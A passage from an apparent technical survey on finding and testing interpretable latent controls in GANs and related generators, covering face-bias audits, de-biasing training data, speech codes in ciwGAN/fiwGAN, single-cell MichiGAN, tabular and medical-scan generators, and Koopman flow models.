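3. Move a random code to a neutral point for skin tone, hair length and gender, then step both ways along each direction. This gives eight matched faces, one for each combination. They made 1,000 such sets.
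4. Have people rate all 8,000 new faces too, and use those ratings as the truth, whatever the generator was meant to draw. In one set, people saw a man where the settings called for a woman.

Collecting five ratings per attribute required 520,000 judgements, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each and took about ten hours. Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded faces that looked fake or ambiguous, then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

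They tested two gender classifiers they had trained themselves. On the parliament portraits, both did worst on dark-skinned women, like the commercial systems. On the matched faces, both made more errors on women than on men, especially women with short hair, but skin tone had no consistent effect. Skin tone also had a negligible effect in a regression that predicted each error from all the rated attributes, while facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all mattered. The portrait results would support adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas the matched-face results would support adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone, and more children.

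The regression can correct for side effects that people rated, but not for others. Two side effects remained:

- Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard. This probably explains why long hair did not raise the error rate for men, since a beard makes a man easier to classify.
- Turning a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. Earrings could help a classifier recognise dark-skinned women in particular, and so hide a real effect of skin tone.

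The finding about skin tone is therefore the most vulnerable to error. StyleGAN2 also tends to generate faces that look Caucasian, so darkening the skin may not change other features that differ between populations. Even if a classifier's errors are due to hair length, it still misclassifies the dark-skinned women in the portraits, so the earlier audit remains a valid measure of who gets worse results.

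*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the approach to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. A generated face has no true identity, so people also had to judge whether two faces belonged to the same person. The benchmark has 48,000 pairs of faces and 555,000 human judgements.

### Training data with a correlation removed

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, used edits to change a classifier's training set instead of its test set. If people in the photographs often wear hats and sunglasses together, a hat classifier may rely on the glasses. For each generated face, their method makes a second face with the same hat score and the opposite glasses score, so that glasses don't predict hats in the added pairs.

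If w_t and w_g are the unit normals of the boundaries for the target (hats) and the protected attribute (glasses), and b_g is the glasses boundary's offset, the partner's code is

$$z' = z - 2\left(\frac{w_g^T z + b_g}{1 - (w_g^T w_t)^2}\right)\big(w_g - (w_g^T w_t)\, w_t\big)$$

The last bracket is the projection that InterFaceGAN uses, and the fraction sets the step size so that the protected score changes sign but keeps its magnitude. For example, if w_t = (1, 0), w_g = (0.6, 0.8), z = (0, 1) and there is no offset, the hat score is 0 and the glasses score is 0.8. The formula gives z' = (0, −1), which keeps the hat score at 0 and changes the glasses score to −0.8. Reflecting z across the glasses boundary would give (−0.96, −0.28), which also reverses the glasses score but lowers the hat score by 0.96.

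The main experiments used CelebA's gender label as the protected attribute. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 26 attributes, first on 162,770 real photographs and then on the same photographs plus 160,000 generated pairs. They measured fairness as the gap between men and women, in percentage points, in the share of positive examples that the classifier misses. They measured overall accuracy by average precision, out of 100.

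| Target attributes | Precision, real only | Precision, with pairs | Gap, real only | Gap, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with labels that do not depend on gender | 83.9 | 83.0 | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| 6 with labels that depend on gender | 78.6 | 77.8 | 25.7 | 23.4 |
| 6 with inconsistent labels | 66.3 | 65.2 | 21.5 | 16.5 |

The gap narrows in every group, while precision falls by about one point. The confidence intervals for the gaps extend 3.5 to 5 points on either side, so it is uncertain how much the gap narrows.

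Another experiment tested whether the gain came from the edits or just from more images. On a separate validation set, a classifier trained on real photographs plus unedited generated faces had a gap of 19.7, compared with 16.1 when the edited partners were included. Adding the unedited faces made the classifier less fair than training on real photographs alone, because the generator had reproduced the correlation and possibly strengthened it. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the edits.

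Partners were harder to make for rare combinations of attributes. Only 2.3% of the training images showed a masculine face with arched eyebrows. When an edit was meant to produce such a face, the eyebrow score from the classifier trained on real photographs changed by 0.41, although it should have stayed the same. For a feminine face without arched eyebrows, a common combination, it changed by only 0.094. Either the edit lost the eyebrows or the classifier could not recognise them on a masculine face. The check cannot separate these explanations, and Ramaswamy and colleagues call it flawed for that reason. Scores for "attractive" also shifted a great deal whichever attribute the edit was supposed to preserve.

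The edited-pair method performed worst on the attributes most strongly correlated with gender. When more than 70% of an attribute's positive examples came from one gender, the gap was 23.9, compared with 14.9 for a rival method that trains a separate classifier for each gender and needs no generated images. Below 70%, the edited-pair method did slightly better than the rival, with a gap of 6.0 compared with 7.0.

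Some of the labels were biased. In CelebA, men labelled "young" look much older than women with that label, so a single boundary for youth fits neither group well. Fitting separate boundaries for men and women cut the gap on gender-dependent attributes from 21.4 to 17.2 without loss of precision. Editing real photographs through GAN inversion took more work and brought no appreciable gain.

### Using a control to make labels

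Researchers can also test a control by using it in a downstream task, which requires no attribute classifier to judge the edits. Voynov and Babenko did this with a background-removal direction that their unsupervised search had found in BigGAN. Moving along this direction turns the background white and leaves the main object in place. They generated an image, moved its latent code along the direction, and marked every pixel in the edited image with an average brightness below 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as part of the object. This produced a mask for the original image without manual annotation.

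Voynov and Babenko restricted the images to the ImageNet categories most common in the target photographs and dropped masks that covered less than 5% or more than half of the picture. They then trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, on the unedited images and their masks. On ECSSD, a set of real photographs with hand-drawn masks of the main object, the U-Net had a mean absolute error of 0.099. This error is the average difference per pixel between the predicted and true masks, where 0 is perfect. A network that marked nothing would have an error of 0.25 on a photograph whose object fills a quarter of it. They describe the result as competitive with other methods that use only image-level labels.

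More data could not replace the control here, because the masks would not exist without it. The result also shows that the direction works across many categories and starting codes, since a direction that often erased or moved the object would have produced useless masks. But the test tolerates some faults, because the edited image is used only to make the mask and need not look realistic, and the size filter removes some failures. A white object would also count as background.

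Style channels can serve as a classifier's inputs. In *Img2Tab*, Song, Shyn and Kim (2023) converted photographs to StyleGAN style values and trained a decision-tree classifier on them that was about as accurate as ordinary image classifiers. Channels for hair length, mustaches and lipstick were important for classifying gender, and a user can exclude an unwanted channel before training. Excluding a channel may not be enough when attributes are correlated, because a classifier that can't use lipstick may rely on other signs of makeup.

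### Is it the control, or just more data?

De Mitri and colleagues note that there are few images of manufacturing faults and rare diseases. To show that controlling the generator helps in such cases, a study has to compare controlled samples with an equal number of uncontrolled ones.

In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, Noriega Cedeño tested whether synthetic scans improve classification without any editing of latent codes. He trained twelve StyleGAN2-ADA generators, one for each combination of diagnosis and viewing plane. Adding their scans to 4,896 real ones did not improve a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees). A small convolutional network improved slightly, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. A larger hybrid network gained 1.02 percentage points in accuracy when a filter selected the synthetic scans and there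 were as many of them as real ones.

*CLUE* (2025) isolates the effect of its control by comparing classifiers trained with controlled and ordinary synthetic images, though it uses a text-to-image model of medical pictures. The control sets how much the images vary in properties that the text prompt doesn't mention, so it doesn't adjust any single named property. A classifier trained on real images reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 93.81%. Adding ordinary synthetic images raised this to 94.44%, and adding controlled ones raised it to 94.76%. About two thirds of the total gain thus came from having more data, and the remaining 0.32 points could easily be chance. The control mattered much more when the classifier was trained only on synthetic images and tested on an outside dataset, where the F1 score was 76.77% with the control and 60.61% without it.

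In *Concept-Guided GAN with Disentangled Representations for Explainable Plant Disease Image Synthesis*, Shams Khoozani, Md Sabri and colleagues built a GAN with separate codes for a leaf's shape, texture and disease pattern. Starting from 100 real grape leaves with black rot, they combined 400 texture variants with five leaf shapes to make 2,000 images. They then trained a classifier to tell black rot from esca, a similar-looking disease. Its accuracy on black rot was 86.7% when trained on real images only, 93.3% when trained on both real and synthetic images, and 96.7% when trained on synthetic images only. Its accuracy on esca was 96.7% in all three cases.

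They did not test images from an ordinary GAN, so the gain may come from the extra images and not from the separate codes. All the accuracies are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of perhaps 30 leaves per disease. If so, the ten-point improvement amounts to only three leaves.

| Study | Measure | Real only | Plus uncontrolled samples | Plus controlled samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
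| Ramaswamy and colleagues, faces | gap between genders (lower is better) | below 19.7 | 19.7 | 16.1 |
| *CLUE*, medical images | F1 score | 93.81% | 94.44% | 94.76% |
| Noriega Cedeño, brain scans | accuracy of the hybrid network | baseline | +1.02 points | not tested |
| Shams Khoozani and colleagues, grape leaves | accuracy on black rot | 86.7% | not tested | 93.3% |

Controlling the samples made the clearest difference on faces, where the edits were designed to correct a known fault in the ordinary samples. The medical and plant studies were mainly short of images, and uncontrolled samples can supply some of those.

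## Speech, time series, tables and cells: evidence outside images

Almost all the controls described so far change images. GANs also generate speech, sensor readings, tables and profiles of gene activity, and many methods for finding latent directions would work on those generators too. The principal component analysis of Härkönen and colleagues, for example, needs only latent codes. But researchers have looked for controls outside images much less often. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Time Series* (2023), a literature review, notes that GANs have had their main impact in computer vision. Fragemann and colleagues restrict their definitions of disentanglement to images for simplicity, but point out that other kinds of data are possible.

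### Why images dominate

A person can see at once that a face has turned or gained glasses, but nobody can see what has changed in a list of 4,000 gene activities. Similarly, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) write in *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* that people judge images and text naturally but find the relationships between a table's columns hard to grasp, even when there are few columns.

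Results on images were quick to produce because people can judge them by eye, but this is a smaller scientific advantage than it seems. Fragemann and colleagues call judging a code by watching the output ineffective and subjective. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, people who saw latent traversals could not reliably tell an entangled model from a disentangled one.

Another possible reason is that convolutional generators build an image from coarse layers to fine ones, which gave StyleGAN separate controls for pose and colour. This works because neighbouring pixels are related. Neighbouring moments in a sound recording are too, so the argument applies equally to speech. It doesn't apply to tables, whose columns have no natural order, or to lists of genes, so generators for these have no coarse and fine layers to control separately.

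Images also come with ready-made measuring tools. InterFaceGAN needs attribute classifiers, and perceptual path length needs a network fitted to human judgements of similarity. Other fields have substitutes for the classifiers, such as software that measures pitch or catalogues of cell types, but not for perceptual distance, because people have no intuitive sense of whether two gene profiles are alike. A researcher could choose another distance, but that choice would determine which directions count as producing large changes.

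The alignment of face photographs, which puts the eyes at about the same pixels in every image, explains little of the success in finding controls for image generators. Researchers have also found controls in BigGAN and in a StyleGAN3 trained on unaligned faces. Tables and gene profiles are better aligned than photographs, since each column means the same thing in every row.

Discrete data cause a more basic problem. A generator learns from how the discriminator responds to small changes in its output. If a pixel's brightness rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the discriminator's estimate changes slightly, and training can follow that slope. A text generator has to pick a word. Raising its score for "cat" from 0.50 to 0.51 either leaves the chosen word as it was or swaps it for another, so there is no slope to follow. This largely explains why GANs for text are rare. Table columns such as blood group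 have the same problem, but sound and most sensor readings are continuous and do not.

*Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) argues that applying the standard GAN loss to a whole time series may not be enough for the generator to learn how each step depends on earlier ones. Researchers therefore had to work on making samples realistic before they could look for controls.

| | Speech | Time series | Tables | Single cells | Medical scans |
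|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can perceive a change | yes, by ear | partly | no | no | yes, but its meaning may need an expert |
| Neighbouring values belong together | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Samples are aligned | if cut into words | sometimes | yes | yes | roughly |
| Values are continuous | yes | usually | mixed | nearly, after processing | yes |

The differences in evidence between these fields best match how easily people can perceive a change in the output. Speech is the only non-image field in which people can easily recognise what a GAN has produced, and it has some of the most detailed evidence.

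### Words as codes in a speech generator

Beguš (2020), in *CiwGAN and fiwGAN*, combined WaveGAN, a convolutional GAN that generates raw audio, with the training objective of InfoGAN, which rewards the generator when another network can recover the input code from its output. The generator turns 100 input numbers into 16,384 audio samples, just over a second of sound. In the simplest version of ciwGAN, five of the inputs form a category code, with one entry set to 1 and the others to 0. The other 95 are random noise between −1 and 1.

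The training data were 3,205 recordings of the words *oily*, *rag*, *suit*, *water* and *year* from TIMIT, a collection of American English speech by more than 600 people. The networks received no labels, but Beguš had cut the recordings into single words and provided as many codes as there were words. Both choices made it easy for the networks to divide the data by word.

To test the codes, Beguš set the active entry to 2, twice its training value, and generated 100 sounds for each code. A phonetically trained speaker who did not know the exact details of the experiment transcribed the sounds.

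| Word assigned to the code | Outputs with that word | Most common other word |
|---|---|---|
| *rag* | 98% | none |
| *water* | 84% | *oily*, 10% |
| *suit* | 72% | *year*, 21% |
| *year* | 70% | *suit*, 12% |
| *oily* | 26% | *water*, 61% |

Beguš matched words to codes after examining these outputs. He assigned *oily* to the code that produced it most often, although that code produced *water* more than twice as often as *oily*. With further training, its success rate rose to 37%. Even with the words matched afterward, this is a stricter test than a row of selected images, because it counts every output for every code and so shows how weak the control is.

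The count measures only which word the generator produced, not whether changing the code also changes the speaker's voice, loudness or speed. A user who wanted the same voice to say another word would need to know that.

In a version with ten words, nine had a clear code, with success rates from 39% to 99%. The exception was *rag*, which had the best code among the five words. The code that produced the most examples of *rag* produced far more of *dark*.

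FiwGAN uses a more compact code, in which three yes-or-no features give 2³ = 8 combinations, one for each of eight words. Six of the eight words had a distinct combination. When Beguš set the active features to 2, the success rates for these six were between 46% and 61%.

The features might also have meanings of their own. The first feature is switched on for *ask*, *greasy* and *suit*, the three words with an "s" sound. It is also on for *dark*, and about 27% of the recordings of *dark* end with a hiss like an "s", probably because the next word in many of the sentences was *suit*. Beguš calculated that four given words would share a feature value by chance only 8.6% of the time. But whether *dark* belongs in the group is debatable, and for the other three words the chance is 43%, because 24 of the 56 ways to choose three of the eight feature combinations share a feature value.

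Other groups among the eight words could also have matched, such as the four with a "k" sound. Two combinations with the first feature off produced s-like sounds in 43 and 41 of 100 outputs, more than the 35 for *dark*. The evidence that this feature controls "s" is therefore weak, and Beguš also says the pattern could be due to chance.

The *dark* combination sometimes produced *start*, although the training data contained neither that word nor the sequence "st". The generator therefore recombined sounds and had not simply memorised its recordings.

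#### Codes far outside the training range

Long steps usually ruin a generated face. Beguš used them deliberately, to find out what each code stood for, and raised the active features from 2 to 15:

| Features | Result at 15, out of 100 outputs |
|---|---|
| on, on, on | *dark*, 100 |
| on, on, off | *ask*, 100 |
| off, off, on | *carry*, 100, of which 13 begin with a sound like "ts" |
| off, on, off | *water*, 100, but shortened |
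| on, off, off | *greasy*, 93 |
| on, off, on | "s", a vowel and "t", 87, but the vowel is not the one in *suit* |
| off, on, on | probably a blend of *like* and *year* |

The combination with every feature off consists of zeros, so it cannot be raised. That left seven usable combinations for eight words, and *like* and *year* apparently ended up with the same one. Beguš recommends training with one word fewer than the number of combinations.

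When the code's features were set to 15, the outputs for a given code were nearly identical, even though the other 97 inputs were still random. This is probably because the generator's first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, so a large enough code value outweighs the noise. If all the weights had size 1, the 97 noise values would add up to a random total with a standard deviation of about 5.7. A feature set to 1 would contribute far less than that, but a feature set to 15 would contribute more than twice as much. Training can give the features larger weights, but raising their values still increases the code's influence relative to the noise.

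Beguš interprets the extreme outputs as the underlying representation of each word. For most words, they match the most common output at a setting of 2, which supports this reading. The shortened *water* and the wrong vowel in *suit* suggest that an extreme output is closer to a caricature than to a normal example. Beguš counted these outputs alone, without the independent transcriber. Setting the code to 15 controls the output reliably but removes all the variety that the noise supplies, so it is more useful for identifying which word a code represents than for generating speech.

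Setting features to values well outside the training range no longer worked on a larger dataset. Beguš trained fiwGAN on all 54,378 words spoken in TIMIT, of which 6,229 are distinct, with 13 binary features and therefore 8,192 combinations. The extreme values now produced unintelligible sound. Beguš then tested 70 combinations with values of 1 or 1.1. Of these, 29 mostly produced one recognisable word, 27 produced a consistent pattern of sounds but no clear word, and 14 produced neither. Some frequent words had several combinations, such as *is*, which had three.

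#### Measuring sound inside the layers

Phoneticians have tools for measuring speech that have no equivalent for images. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2021) apply these tools inside the generator. They average all the feature maps of a layer after its activation function to get a single curve over time, then measure the curve's pitch, intensity, duration and formants (the resonances that distinguish vowels). By changing one latent variable in small steps and repeating the measurements, they can see where in the network the variable takes effect.

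A layer in a speech generator can represent frequencies only up to half its number of time steps per second. WaveGAN's layers output 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and finally 16,384 steps for the same second of sound, so the limits for the first four are about 31, 125, 500 and 2,000 Hz. Duration and intensity can therefore appear in the earliest layer. The pitch of most women's voices, around 200 Hz, can appear directly only from the layer with 1,024 steps, and the higher formants only in the output. Speech generators thus have a division between coarse and fine layers like StyleGAN's, with the advantage that researchers can check it with an instrument.

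### Time series and heart signals

There is little evidence of controls for other time series. *Towards Explainable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yu's 2022 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, reports that principal-component directions in a conditional GAN's embedding space (the vectors that represent its inputs) give fine control over the generated samples. This work appears alongside an analysis of missing object classes, which suggests the samples are images, so it is not evidence that principal components can control a time series. The thesis describes its time-series work separately. That work proposes two training losses based on dynamic time warping, which compares two series after stretching time to line them up, and they improved the generated series by up to 9% on Yu's metric.

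Researchers can use medical measurements to score codes for signals that few people can read. In *Latent Verse*, Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues (2026) present a tool that computes DCI, the mutual information gap and other measures for any table of codes with labels. They applied it to heart data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, using codes that existing encoders had computed from electrocardiograms and heart MRI scans. One label was the PQ interval, the time the electrical signal takes to pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart. The electrocardiogram codes concentrated this information in fewer coordinates than the MRI codes.

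A clinical measurement like this is a better reference than an attribute classifier, which may share the generator's correlations. It can still mislead if the score is badly chosen. Few people in the data had pulmonary hypertension, so a predictor could reach high accuracy by almost always predicting that patients don't have it. Alafrange and colleagues point out that measuring how well the predictor ranks patients is more informative in this case. Their codes come from encoders, which describe signals but cannot generate them, so locating the PQ interval in a code does not show that anyone could control it.

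### Cells and untried drugs

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in individual cells, giving several thousand numbers per cell. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Omics Data* describes an early conditional GAN for such data by Ghahramani and colleagues, in which small steps through the latent space produced small changes in a cell's state.

Yu and Welch (2021), in *MichiGAN*, compared a plain GAN with several VAEs on this kind of data. The GAN generated more realistic cells, and the VAEs had more disentangled codes. MichiGAN combines the two in separate steps:

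1. Train a β-TCVAE, which favours independent coordinates, and compute a code for every real cell.
2. Train a conditional GAN on the pairs of codes and cells, so that its generator produces a realistic cell for a given code.

The GAN replaces the VAE's decoder. Yu and Welch expected this to help when several cell types have similar codes, because the VAE's decoder would produce an average of them.

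They tested the idea on 10,000 simulated cells with four known factors: the laboratory batch, the branch of development, the stage along that branch, and the total amount of RNA. Since there was no encoder for the generated cells, they estimated each cell's factors from the three most similar cells in the original data. They then calculated a correlation gap, which works like the mutual information gap but uses rank correlation. These are the results for the dataset in which the stage has a nonlinear effect:

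| Model | Mutual information gap | Correlation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| MichiGAN, codes from principal components | – | 0.68 |
| MichiGAN, codes from β-TCVAE | – | 0.15 |
| Plain GAN | – | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN version | – | 0.04 |

The two scores rank the codes in nearly opposite orders, and only the correlation gap is available for the GANs. By that measure, MichiGAN with β-TCVAE codes is hardly better than the plain GAN, whose score has a standard deviation of 0.06 across five runs. Both versions of MichiGAN score within 0.04 of their source, which shows that MichiGAN preserves whatever code it receives, so an entangled code will produce entangled controls.

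Yu and Welch also needed a substitute for visual latent traversals. They plotted 41,965 real mouse cells and the generated cells on a two-dimensional map that places similar cells close together. Starting from a heart cell, they varied one coordinate at a time. Seven of MichiGAN's ten coordinates had no clear effect, much like the inactive coordinates of VAEs trained on images. Varying one of the other three moved the generated cells gradually from connective tissue to epithelial cells, which line organs, and varying another moved them through the cells of the immune system. The known types of the real cells made it possible to interpret these paths, which could not have been done from the gene activities alone.

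The plain GAN's coordinates showed no such pattern. This is expected given the GAN objective. The test covered only single coordinates, so it can't rule out useful directions that combine several.

#### Checking an edit against the real result

A generator's changes to cells can be tested by experiment, because a laboratory can treat a type of cell with a drug and measure the outcome. An edit that ages a face by thirty years can't be checked this way, because nobody can photograph the same person at that age on demand. Yu and Welch used data on three types of human cancer cell and 18 drugs, and withheld three combinations of cell type and drug from training.

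To predict a missing combination of cell type and drug, they used the same arithmetic as for faces with glasses. They computed the average difference between the codes of two cell types across the other drugs, then added it to the codes of the second type treated with that drug. This assumes that the difference between cell types is the same for every drug. Each missing combination can be predicted from either of the other two cell types, which gives six predictions in total.

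All six predictions were closer on the map to the real treated cells than the starting cells were. But only the two predictions for one combination matched the real cells well, and the four for the other combinations did not overlap with them. Across all combinations, a random forest was significantly worse at telling real cells from MichiGAN's than from β-TCVAE's when the codes were random draws from the encoder's distribution, but not when they were the distribution's means.

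Yu and Welch then devised a measure of how much more spread out the predicted codes were than those of the real cells. When they retrained without the three combinations that did best on this measure, the predictions covered most of the real cells in all six cases. The measure therefore identifies when the arithmetic works. But computing it requires the codes of the real treated cells, so it can't be used to predict failures for combinations nobody has tried.

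### Tables: choosing a value or finding a control

CTGAN, a 2019 GAN for tables, has a built-in control, so users do not need to discover one. Its generator receives a condition vector with one entry for every possible value of every categorical column. Suppose a table records whether a patient smokes (yes or no) and the patient's blood group (A, B, AB or O). The vector for blood group B is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Training penalises the generator if the row it produces has a different blood group. Training also uses conditions for rare values more often than those values occur in the data, because otherwise the generator would rarely be trained to produce them.

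As in any conditional GAN, the meaning of each entry in the vector is known in advance, but the vector covers only categorical columns and can specify only one value at a time. Setting a value also conditions on it rather than intervening, in the sense of the CausalGAN example, so if smokers in the data are older than average, asking for smokers will produce older patients.

In a GAN that generates tables, a latent direction would be useful for controlling factors that have no column of their own, since columns such as age are already labelled. A patient's general frailty, for example, might lower weight, raise the number of prescriptions and lengthen hospital stays together. Published searches for such directions in table GANs seem to be rare, partly because GANs have strong competition on tables. Kapar and colleagues note that generators built from decision trees match or outperform deep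 learning on tables with much less computation.

Anyone who found a latent direction in a table generator would need a way to judge its effect other than by looking at samples. Kapar and colleagues offer a method for a related problem, finding how synthetic rows differ from real ones. They train a classifier to tell the two apart and then analyse what it relies on. One of their tools shuffles a single column and measures how much the classifier's error rate rises. If the error rate is 10% and shuffling age raises it to 30%, the generator has made some mistake with age or its relationship to other columns. If shuffling the postcode changes nothing, the classifier isn't using the postcode.

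A researcher could use the same method to test a control by training the classifier to distinguish rows from before and after an edit. The classifier would rely on the columns that the edit had changed, including any that nobody thought to check, so this test would be stricter than re-scoring with a fixed list of attributes. However, Kapar and colleagues warn that shuffling can give inaccurate results when columns are strongly correlated, and side effects are most likely in those columns.

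Researchers often know some of the factors behind scientific data but not others. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, use this partial knowledge in a VAE. They reserve one latent coordinate for each known physical quantity, such as a property of a galaxy, and train it to match the measured value. The remaining coordinates capture everything else and may stay entangled with each other. Penalties discourage correlation between the two groups. Researchers therefore don't need to work out what the reserved coordinates represent, but the method doesn't guarantee that the others are interpretable.

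### Medical scans as a halfway case

Medical scans are images, so the methods work on them unchanged, but an untrained viewer may not know what a change means. In *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022) trained a small GAN and a VAE on 246,016 slices from chest CT scans of 1,010 patients. They then applied Voynov and Babenko's method, which learns latent directions that a second network can tell apart.

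Eight directions appeared consistently: the body's width, height, overall size, thickness, rotation and vertical position in the picture, breast size, and the position of the slice along the body. Although the training data contained only separate two-dimensional slices, moving along the last direction produced slices from higher or lower in the chest, so the generators had learned something about the body's three-dimensional structure.

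The first author, who had no formal training in reading medical images, named the directions after viewing eight animations and then eight still images of each. All eight names describe the shape or position of the body, which are visible without medical training. None describes a disease, although many of the scans came from lung cancer screening. It is unclear whether the generators had no direction for disease or the first author could not recognise one. Schön and colleagues acknowledge that a more experienced evaluator might have found more interesting directions.

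Reconstructor accuracy was again a poor guide to interpretability. With 100 directions in the GAN, the larger of two reconstructors reached an accuracy of 0.95 and the smaller 0.93, but the smaller one gave more directions that were easy to interpret. The VAE's directions were easier to tell apart than the GAN's in every setting, although its images were much worse (an FID of 93.9 against 33.4). A better way to score the directions would require radiologists to rate up to a hundred of them, but the reason for using an unsupervised method was to avoid expensive expert labels.

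### Diffusion and flow models

Turan, Siozopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators*, gave a flow model the kind of compact latent space that GANs have and most of their successors lack. They start with a trained flow model and add an encoder g that turns any intermediate picture into 1,024 numbers. Training makes these numbers change over time according to one fixed matrix L, so a single calculation leads from the noise x₀ to the image x₁:

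$$g(1, x_1) = e^{L}\, g(0, x_0)$$

A decoder then converts the result into a picture. A consistency loss requires the calculation to match the original model at every moment, not only at the end.

The code has the same ambiguity as stroke generators A and B, since any invertible linear transformation of the code works equally well if L is changed to match. But L has special directions, called modes, that each grow or shrink at their own rate. Turan and colleagues added each mode to the codes of small face images and used CLIP to check whether the images moved closer to a description such as "glasses". Their coherence score is the share of images that moved closer minus the share that moved away, so a score of 0.52 means that 76% moved closer.

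| Property | Best mode, with consistency loss | Best mode, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Brown hair | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Smile | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Young | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The consistency loss matters a great deal for glasses and brown hair and hardly at all for smiles. The scores are the best among about a thousand modes, so selection inflates them. With 100 test images, for example, the best of a thousand modes with no real effect would typically score about 0.3. The score also ignores side effects and the size of the change. The same directions worked when transferred back to the original flow model's noise, but only with the consistency loss; without it, the edited pictures contained visible artifacts.

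Diffusion models also separate coarse controls from fine ones, much as StyleGAN does, but across time steps instead of layers. Kong and colleagues assign abstract concepts to the early steps, when the picture is still mostly noise, and fine details to the late steps.

Research has moved to new kinds of generator more than to new kinds of data. Turan and colleagues tested mainly on faces and 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, and Kong and colleagues on text-to-image models. The use of sparse autoencoders on language models has now produced a large literature on interpretable features for text, but those models predict text piece by piece and have no short latent code to search. Turan and colleagues say that nothing in their method depends on the type of data, but they leave audio and 3D shapes for future work.
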